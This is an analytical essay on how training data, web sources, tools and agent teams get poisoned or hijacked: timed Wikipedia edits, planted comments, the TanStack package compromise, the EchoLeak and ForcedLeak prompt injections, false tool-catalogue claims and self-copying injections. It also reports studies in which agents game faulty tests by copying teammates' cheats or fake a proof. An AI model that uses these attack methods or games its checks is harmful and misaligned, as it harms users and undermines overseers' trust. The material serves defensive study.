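The drawback can be even greater for text, because developers often want the changes, such as a corrected date in an encyclopedia article. A hashed snapshot avoids this problem, but then the timing of the snapshot matters a great deal.

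### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly. But developers usually train on a snapshot that Wikipedia publishes, and a false edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, it took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict from the previous snapshot when it would reach a given article. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. About 32% of the edits that editors later reversed had lasted longer than that.

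From these figures, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of articles could have carried a planted edit into the snapshot. Estimates for 35 other languages were generally higher, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias had more predictable snapshots. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they accept that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to change articles on this scale, so the 6.5% is more useful as an estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit would succeed.

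### Comments on other people's pages

Unlike Wikipedia, many pages with a comment box have no editors watching for vandalism. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a stranger's comment would end up in training data.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found that 3.4% had comments. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of these. The researchers then applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Rules on features like length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters passed 5.5% of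 the pages.

The chance that a planted comment reaches the training data from a randomly chosen page is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the collection, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

This figure could be too high, since most of the attempts fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 successful comments. The figure could also be too low, since the planted comments replaced ones that had already passed each site's spam checks and moderators, and a large number of new comments might not get through. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The estimate also leaves out the chance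 that the crawler never returns to the page.

The planted text hardly affected how often pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. The filters score each page as a whole, so a bad comment can pass because it sits below a good article. Comments that a language model rewrote over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not pass significantly more often.

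### What planted opinions did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows scores before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests. This tuning used only clean data. The percentages in the headings are the poison's share of the pretraining text.

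| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning: no poison | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.1% | After tuning: no poison | After: 0.001% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, even the smallest dose shifted the largest model by 11 points. Tuning removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. The two or three points left in the largest model could be noise, since the test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies.

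An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), found that such effects last longer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training text for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four behaviours they planted, including a preference for one product over another, survived later training, but the fourth, a backdoor for answering harmful requests, did not. The two studies used different data for the later training, and the largest model in the earlier study was about five times as big as the largest in the other, so it is unclear how much of a planted preference would survive in a current assistant.

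The 190,000 attempts and the training results also involve very different amounts of poison. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the 0.001% dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length tested. The figure of 250 documents comes from a different attack, in which each document contained hundreds of random tokens. Graf and colleagues therefore have good evidence that comments can reach training data, but not that 250 short comments would change an assistant's opinions.

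The two kinds of poison also respond differently to cleaning. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2% of the gibberish survived, compared with 65.3% of the claims that one company was better than another, which keep their meaning when paraphrased.

### Malicious packages with accurate provenance

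A source can also become unsafe without changing owners or accepting comments. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages belonging to TanStack, a project that makes tools for building web applications. The packages stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them, then tried to infect other packages that the victims maintained. The infection spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

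According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a change to the project's code. An automated test ran the proposed code before anyone approved it, and the code left altered files in a store that the project's release process also used. Hours later, the release process started when a maintainer approved someone else's harmless change. It loaded the altered files, which used its credentials to publish the malicious packages.

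Each of these packages carried valid build provenance, a signed record of which repository and automated process had produced it. The record correctly listed a GitHub machine, TanStack's repository and its normal release process. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software, points out that such a record covers what ran but can't establish that the maintainers intended it. The signature would have exposed an impostor working from another repository, but this attacker was working inside TanStack's own release process.

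The SLSA project argues that a build system meeting its Level 3 standard would have blocked the attack, because Level 3 requires each build to be isolated from the others. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. The argument is convincing for this attack, though the project has an interest in defending its standards. It also acknowledges that they don't cover the unsafe test that let the attacker in.

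The packages fetched part of the malicious code from a genuine-looking address that named TanStack's repository, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). GitHub also serves files from outsiders' copies of a repository under the original's address, so the attacker didn't need permission to change TanStack's repository.

A similar case followed in June, when an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, notes that their provenance was accurate too. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, again with valid provenance. A newspaper that signed its articles automatically would face the same risk if an intruder got into its publishing system.

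### Smaller units and longer waits

People who favour allowlists can reply that these attacks are a reason to improve the lists, for example by approving parts of a page instead of whole domains. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the article. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added user text with more suspicion.

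Removing comments would stop the attack they studied, but would also discard useful text. For example, the best explanation of a router fault may be a customer's reply on a support forum. Removing comments also wouldn't help with an expired domain, whose new owner controls the whole page, or with the TanStack packages.

Delay helps when someone is likely to notice a malicious edit soon. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia delay releasing each snapshot and first apply corrections from trusted moderators. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because an attacker could no longer predict when to edit a given article. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to reverse a malicious edit, a randomly timed edit would miss the snapshot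 about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of the time.

A delay would also have protected users of TanStack. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware reached two employees' computers and stole some credentials from its internal code repositories. OpenAI had been introducing a setting that refuses newly published packages, but those two computers didn't have it yet. An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after it began, so even a one-day wait would have been enough.

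TanStack's maintainers think they were lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which attracted attention. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes and breaking news, and it does little against a bought domain, since the new owner can leave a poisoned picture in place for years.

### Signed authors and independent agreement

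Signatures from authors would catch some changes that certificates miss. The buyer of an expired domain can easily get a new certificate, but not the previous owner's private key. If developers had recorded the matching public key and required content to be signed with the private one, the attacker would have gained nothing by buying the domain. A signature on a comment is less useful, because a developer usually knows nothing about the person who signed it.

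For software, SLSA recommends signed records of how each change entered the source code, including who made it and whether it passed review. A rule requiring review would probably have blocked the Red Hat packages, because that attacker bypassed review. The rule would not have blocked the TanStack packages, because the malicious files came from the shared store and the changes that triggered the releases were legitimate.

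Another approach is to require agreement among several sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Suppose each of three sites has a 1% chance of carrying a particular planted claim. The chance that all three carry it is one in a million if the sites are independent, but still 1% if one person controls them all.

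Independence is hard to establish on the web. A rule that counted each site separately would treat the Pravda network's 88 sites as 88 sources. A developer could group sites by owner, but that wouldn't stop the comment attack, which places the same claim on sites with different owners. The rule has to count independent authors, and most pages don't reliably identify their authors. The rule would also reject a true claim that only one page makes, such as the lone Turkish debunking. Carlini and colleagues left the details to later research.

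Agreement is easier to test for software. Independent groups, which SLSA calls rebuilders, can build a package from the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. If the build is reproducible, the results should be identical. Clean rebuilds of the TanStack packages would not have matched the malicious ones. Rebuilding the Red Hat packages would probably have reproduced the malware, because the attacker had put it in the source code. Ordinary writing can't be tested this way, because two honest reporters will describe the same event differently.

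### Removing bad text quickly

The last reply is that no source stays clean forever, so operators should be ready to remove a bad one quickly. In the TanStack case, the malicious versions were detected quickly, but people could still install them for hours because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. For most of those versions, the team could only mark them as unsafe and ask npm's staff to delete them.

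Removing trust can also hurt honest users. The malware reached code repositories at OpenAI that held the certificates the company uses to sign its apps. OpenAI blocked Apple's approval of any new Mac software signed with the old certificate, but gave users about a month, until 12 June, before revoking it completely. Revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine copies of the apps. OpenAI had found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

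Removing bad material protects only people who haven't used it yet. Removing the TanStack malware could not recover keys it had already stolen, and reverting a false Wikipedia edit does not change snapshots that developers have already downloaded.

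## Whether source lists work for agents that browse and use tools

An operator can remove a bad source quickly only if it knows which sources its system uses. When an agent browses the web, the sources depend on what the user asks. Suppose the router customer wants to know why her connection drops every evening. The answer may be on her internet provider's outage page, in a forum post about one faulty batch of routers, or in notes that an engineer published last week. The operator can't review these pages in advance because it doesn't know she will need them.

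The operator can make the list longer, but every new entry is another source that could go wrong.

### How risk grows with the list

If each source has a probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, and the sources are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* sources is compromised is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses 0.1% for *p*, which is an illustration and not a measured rate:

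| Sources on the list | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Expected number of compromised sources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Independence means that a compromise at one source doesn't make a compromise at another more likely, but real websites share hosting companies, publishing software and owners. If 100 sites all ran on one provider's system and failed only when that system did, the chance of at least one compromise would be 0.1% instead of 9.5%, but any compromise would affect all 100 sites at once. The expected number of compromised sites is the same in both cases.

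A compromised site harms a user only if her agent visits it before someone repairs it. If a compromise lasts a week and agents pick listed sites at random, about one visit in 52,000 would reach a compromised site. A person whose agent opens 20 pages a day would reach one about every seven years, but a company whose agents open a million pages a day would reach about 19 daily.

That rate depends on how secure the average site is, so it is the same for a list of 100 sites as for a list of 10,000 if the average is the same. A longer list is still more dangerous, for two reasons. Operators tend to add the best-run sites first, so the average probably gets worse as the list grows. Attackers can also pick the weakest site on the list and put a page there on a subject that few others cover, as Guerra and colleagues did with their planted pages, so that search results lead agents to it.

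### Domain lists in web tools

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can limit searches to a list of up to 100 domains or block up to 100, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. Each entry also covers its subdomains. A list suits a narrow medical question like the one in the documentation's example, where a search about semaglutide, a diabetes drug, is limited to five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization.

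When a developer gives an OpenAI agent web search and keeps the default settings, the agent searches the live internet with no domain filter.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes similar lists for Claude. A developer can approve one section of a site, such as its blog, instead of the whole site. Anthropic warns that some letters in other alphabets look identical to English ones, so a false domain can look like a real one and get past a filter. It recommends checking lists regularly for such characters.

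In these tools, an allowlist names domains or parts of domains, so the agent misses every useful page elsewhere. The router customer's agent would need her provider's site and the right forum on its list before she asked her question. A developer who relies on a list should also test it. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is a single report about blocklists, but the test is easy to repeat.

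### A new list for each task

Google's Chrome browser selects the sites relevant to each task instead of using a fixed list. It identifies sites by their origins, roughly their addresses, which browsers have long used to stop one site from reading another's data. An agent can undermine this separation because it moves between sites where the user is signed in and can carry information from one to the next.

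*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. To fill a shopping basket with the ingredients for a recipe, the agent only needs to read the recipe site, but it needs to click and type on the shop's site. When the agent wants to visit a new origin, a separate model that is not shown web content decides whether the origin is relevant. Chrome also hides from the agent any parts of a page that load from unrelated origins, such as advertisements.

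But a relevant page isn't necessarily trustworthy. The router page with the hidden line is highly relevant to the customer's question, so Chrome should let the agent read it. If her webmail is not in the writable set, the agent still can't forward her emails, even if the page contains instructions to do so. If she has also asked the agent to write to the support team, her webmail has to be writable and this protection disappears. Chrome then depends on other layers. For example, a second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal, and Chrome asks for the user's approval before the agent sends a message.

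The drawback is that the relevance check will sometimes block a useful site or interrupt the user. Parker writes that this balance is hard to get right at the first attempt, and Chrome began with a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes Chrome as limiting agents to relevant origins but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. Neither post gives figures for how often attacks succeed or the check blocks something useful.

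### Checking where information can go

An agent can leak information by opening a web address, without sending an email or filling in a form. If a hidden instruction makes the agent open an address that contains a customer's account number, the site's owner can read the number in the site's records.

OpenAI considered letting agents open links only to well-known sites, but its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this falls short. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

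OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations keeps an index of addresses it has found on the public web. The agent can automatically open any address in the index. If an address isn't there, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. An address made up to carry one customer's account number is unlikely to be in the index.

This check allows far more of the web than a list of 100 domains, but it hinders access to new or private pages. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation on every link to those sites. OpenAI says a page that passes the check can still contain false statements or harmful instructions.

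Under Anthropic's rule, Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in a user's message, in the output of a tool that the developer runs, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. Claude can't fetch an address that it has composed itself. Anthropic's newer documentation adds that Claude will refuse an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the developer's instructions or the user's message included that credential. Developers can switch off any of the three permitted sources. They might switch off tool output, for example, because a tool that runs code written by Claude may print an address that Claude composed, and the default settings would then accept it.

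The rule prevents Claude from opening a manufacturer's support page by guessing its address, even when the guess would be right. Claude has to find the page through a search first. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters.

Under Anthropic's default settings, an agent can follow a link on a hostile page because the page counts as an earlier result. OpenAI's check would allow the link only if the crawler had already recorded that address. Neither rule fully prevents leaks, because a page can offer several permitted links and the agent's choice can reveal a little about what it knows. Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk and advises developers not to use the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted text.

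OpenAI offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began to extend to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no request reaches an outside site. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the features that the mode removes or restricts, including images in answers, the research tool, agent mode and file downloads. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode.

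Hostile text can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that a stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection, and quotes OpenAI's warning that data could still leak through connected apps. The stored copy of the router page, for example, would include its hidden line. Lockdown Mode, the link check and Anthropic's rule mainly keep what the agent knows secret. They do much less to protect the integrity of what it reads, which was Biba's concern.

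### Two leaks through approved addresses

An allowlist can fail even as a control on outgoing data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could include confidential information in its answer in a way that sent the information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

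Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, identify three checks that failed:

- Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, because its author had written it like an ordinary business request to a colleague.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise one way of writing them.
- The list of approved addresses from which the chat window could load images included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites on request.

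The third failure is similar to OpenAI's objection about forwarding. Microsoft's list correctly blocked unknown sites, but it included a Microsoft service that would contact any address, which in effect approved every address. An operator therefore has to check what a stranger can use each listed service to do, as well as who runs it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the researchers published it, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Its changes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral note that excluding these messages makes Copilot less useful, since an email from a customer may be what the employee needs.

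Researchers at Noma Security found a vulnerability, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Agentforce agents can process replies to the public web forms that businesses use to collect details from potential customers. The researchers submitted a form containing hidden instructions, and when an employee asked the agent to process it, the agent collected customer data and sent it to an outside server.

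Salesforce's list of approved domains should have stopped the transfer, but one of those domains had expired and was for sale, as Salesforce Ben reports from Noma's account. Anyone who bought it could have received the data at an approved address. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in lists of training images, except that here the domain would have received data instead of supplying it. The list failed only after the agent had already followed a stranger's instructions.

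Salesforce bought back the domain, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. It also began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for anything its agents send out, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Salesforce therefore replaced a badly kept allowlist with another one, which it promised to maintain. That is reasonable, because the company knows its own services and the list can be short. Maintaining the list becomes harder once customers add entries. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes how administrators can approve outside services, and its example is Google Docs, where anyone can create a document.

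Public forms have also remained a problem as an entry point. In April 2026, Capsule Security reported that attackers could use them to extract company data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Salesforce and Microsoft have released patches.

### Lists, detectors and tasks that depend on the page

EchoLeak's email got past a detector because it read like office correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and in tests it made ChatGPT do what the attacker wanted half the time. OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because doing so would mean detecting a lie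 without the necessary context.

OpenAI limits what a deceived agent can do, much as a company limits the refunds a customer service worker can give. OpenAI publishes no catch rates for the filters, but tests by Nasr and colleagues support its view of them. The model's training makes it refuse in most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, and the link check is meant to handle the rest.

A fair comparison of lists and detectors would count the tasks each makes impossible as well as the attacks each stops. An empty allowlist would stop every attack from the web, but the agent couldn't do any task that requires browsing. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of prompt injection that many existing tests fail to count such losses because the user's request already contains everything the agent needs, so a defence can score well by ignoring whatever the agent reads.

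The AgentPI test uses tasks in which the right action depends on something the agent finds along the way, such as a setting in a file. None of the eight defences tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Text filters cost little to run but didn't reliably protect against more sophisticated attacks. Controls on actions set firmer limits, but some made the agent cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected one, and others refused so early that the agent couldn't do complex tasks.

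The researchers sort defences by whether they act on the text, the model or the agent's actions, so their results provide little direct evidence about lists of approved websites. But the same difficulty would arise with a list whenever the setting an agent needs is in a file on an unlisted site.

### Tools as sources

An agent reads its tools' descriptions and output as well as web pages. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a publisher describe what a tool does and how to use it. An organisation can keep an allowlist of approved tools, and publishers can sign their releases, but the altered version of Cline and the TanStack packages show that compromised software can come from a publisher's real account.

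A tool that is safe by itself may also be dangerous in combination with another. A search tool brings in text from strangers, and a company database holds secrets. In its search documentation, OpenAI advises developers whose research involves private records to run public searches and private MCP lookups in separate requests. This makes it less likely that the model will have private records in its context together with a hostile web page that could lead it to leak them. Anthropic does not let Claude fetch addresses that appear only in results from its MCP connector.

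These measures limit hidden commands and leaks, but they don't help an agent choose among tools when every publisher wants its own tool chosen. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies this problem in catalogues of software packages. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a package, and the agent finds two that might fit. The first, connreef, has 69 times as many weekly downloads and a release that is 14 months newer. But the description of the second, poolwarden, falsely says that connreef is no longer developed and that poolwarden has replaced it. The agent installs poolwarden.

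The publisher used its own account to write in its own entry and gave the agent no instructions. A filter that looks for commands would find none, and an allowlist that includes the catalogue would admit both entries. Source labels like CaMeL's don't solve the problem either. The user asked for a package without naming one, so the name has to come from the catalogue. Accepting only names from the user would make the task impossible, while a rule that allows names from the catalogue would also allow poolwarden.

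Louck and colleagues tested 72 such pairs of packages from four software ecosystems, and the false sentence changed the model's choice in all of them. It still did so in 69 when they attached a valid signature to the entry. In half of its replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature shows only who published the package. Other models were less easily misled. Across eight released versions, the success rate ranged from zero to 100%, and a further 13 agents made the wrong choice in 50.7% of decisions.

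### Who may make which claim

Louck and colleagues propose that a system should ask whether a publisher has standing to make a particular claim. They define standing as a relation between the person who makes a claim and the thing it is about. Suppose publisher *p* says that some property *a* of package *x* has the value *v*. In the simplest case, the rule is:

*p* has standing if *p* is the owner of *x*

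The publisher of poolwarden may describe poolwarden, but may not announce that connreef is finished. The rule doesn't depend on *v*, so the system can apply it without checking whether the claim is true. It only has to look up who owns connreef, which the catalogue already records. An ordinary allowlist accepts or rejects everything a source publishes, whereas this rule can accept one sentence in a description and reject the next.

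The idea comes from older languages for controlling access to computers. In one of them, DKAL, a program that receives a statement records only that someone said it, and needs another rule to treat the statement as fact. A package catalogue records who wrote each description, but that information is usually lost by the time the text reaches the agent.

Labeling each description as the publisher's own opinion had no effect in the basic version of the test. In all 72 cases, the agent repeated the label and then relied on the false claim anyway. The strongest labels the researchers could devise left 4.2% of the attack in place and disturbed more honest choices than deleting the sentence did. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the rule.

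The researchers' system uses a program to work out what each sentence is about, compares that with the ownership record, and flags claims about other publishers' packages. It flagged 0.9% of ordinary pairs. When they used it only to decide which entries to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had previously worked and changed none of 348 honest choices.

Applying it everywhere did more harm. Deleting every flagged sentence changed 0.9% of honest choices for one agent and 2.6% for another, while deleting the whole description changed 12.7% and 21.0%. Even with sentence deletion, the affected publishers kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions. Among the 13 further agents, deleting sentences reduced wrong choices from 50.7% to 10.3%.

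The rule doesn't cover some attacks. A publisher has standing to describe its own package, so it can falsely call the package the fastest or the safest. ToolHijacker, which Louck and colleagues consider the strongest published attack of this kind, uses such claims. An entry can also suggest how the agent should choose, for example by recommending whichever package has a certain feature. Such a recommendation isn't about any particular package, so there is no owner to look up.

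The rule can also block useful criticism. If connreef really had been abandoned or contained a serious security flaw, a rival might be the first to report it. An operator could accept such reports from independent reviewers, but would then need a list of trusted reviewers and have to decide who belongs on it.

This approach suits catalogues because they record an owner for every entry. The open web has no such record for most subjects, although the approach would work for some facts. For example, the stranger's copy of the router page changes the manufacturer's helpline number. An agent that knew the manufacturer's domain could reject that number because the stranger has no standing to give it. But the same test would also reject the engineer's explanation of the evening faults, which the customer needs, because the engineer has no official standing either.

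## Whether source trust survives when agents read each other

The standing rule works only if the agent has a record of who made each claim. A package catalogue keeps that record, but teams of agents often lose it. One agent reads several sources and passes on a summary in its own words. The next agent has a record of who wrote the summary, but not of where its contents came from.

### One false claim in four steps

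Suppose the router customer asks a team of agents whether she should replace her R200 router, and tells them to order a new one if so. A research agent finds a page on a rival company's site that falsely claims the R200 no longer gets security updates.

| Step | What the text contains | Who vouches for it | Where the claim came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The R200 no longer gets security updates, and the R300 replaces it | The rival, through its site's certificate | The rival |
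| Research agent's notes | Security updates for the R200 have ended | The research agent | The rival |
| Summary agent's report | Replace the R200, preferably with an R300 | The summary agent | The rival |
| Purchasing agent's order | One R300 | The purchasing agent, for the customer | The rival |

Each agent acts in good faith on what it read, and if the agents sign their messages, every signature is valid. An allowlist of agents would admit all the messages, and a filter for hidden instructions would find none. By the third row, a competitor's sales pitch has become advice from the customer's own assistant. The car that moved in response to another car's lie, and truthfully reported moving, passed on a falsehood in much the same way.

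The research agent could have rejected the claim because the rival has no authority to announce that another company's updates are ending. The purchasing agent can't reject it on those grounds, because it can't tell from what it reads that the claim came from the rival.

### What agent identity schemes attest

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents built by different companies work together. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, provider, address and skills and how to connect to it. The provider can sign the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the agent has the listed skills, and it doesn't cover the agent's later messages.

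Registry proposals aim to show who owns a given key. Under the Agent Name Service, a 2025 design modelled on the DNS, an authority would check each applicant and issue a certificate showing that the registry accepted that name for that key. How reliably the certificate identifies the owner depends on the checks, which could be as strict as those for registering vehicles or as light as those for registering websites.

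Both schemes would help expose an impostor, and a registry could revoke a compromised agent's certificate. In the router example, the schemes could confirm the identities of the agents in the third column, but they would provide no information about the fourth column.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave without any outside text. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

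Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test, and rejected otherwise. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to the statement in the team's instructions that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without the statement when the record was empty.

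Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw them (34%) cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems slightly too strong for the reviewer experiment, since 34% is far below 94%, though still several times the rate for agents working alone.

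The reviewer labelled the rejected code but left it in the record, whereas a content filter would normally remove it. Vaid leaves testing removal to future research. The experiment is therefore good evidence against leaving bad text readable with a warning label, but it provides little evidence about filters that delete the text. The reviewer and the workers were the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model that copies a cheat in one role can recognise it in another.

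The effect of warnings from honest teammates depended on timing. When the record had no labels, 20% of agents cheated after reading a warning in the team's chat. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

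The result also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The first cheat was planted in most experiments, and all the tasks involved programming, so the 94% is not a forecast for agents in general.

A shared library of accepted work caused a similar problem in a Google DeepMind study, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent redefined the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to the library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes that safety properties of single agents often fail to carry over to groups. Approving each agent separately for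 an allowlist is therefore not enough to make the team's shared record trustworthy.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Some injections tell the agent that reads them to pass them on. Morris II, an early demonstration, targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a test with 20 hand-offs. The injection copied itself and delivered its harmful payload nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate with Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to 64%.

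Those models are now old, but newer systems have similar problems. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a 63% success rate across five models in a test installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between different agent platforms through stored files. It finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing and presents this as a reversal of traditional integrity models, but Biba's strict policy already restricted reading for this reason.

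In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each assistant worked for a different person, had its own private memory, and had no direct contact with the others. An assistant that read a poisoned file could save the attacker's message to memory and later write it into a new file. When its user shared that file, the recipient's assistant could read it and spread the message in the same way.

The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each. The attack spread through four successive assistants in 24% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, it reached 60% to 80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. One file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Resetting an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could be reinfected by reading a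 file still in circulation.

These headline results depend on a service run by the attacker. The infected assistant sent each new file to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full message. Without the service, the message degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased it. An allowlist of outgoing addresses would therefore block the main version of the attack, even if the assistants could still read any file. The attack was also expensive to develop for stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

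*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found self-copying prompt injections in its own tests, where simulated agents copied them into emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

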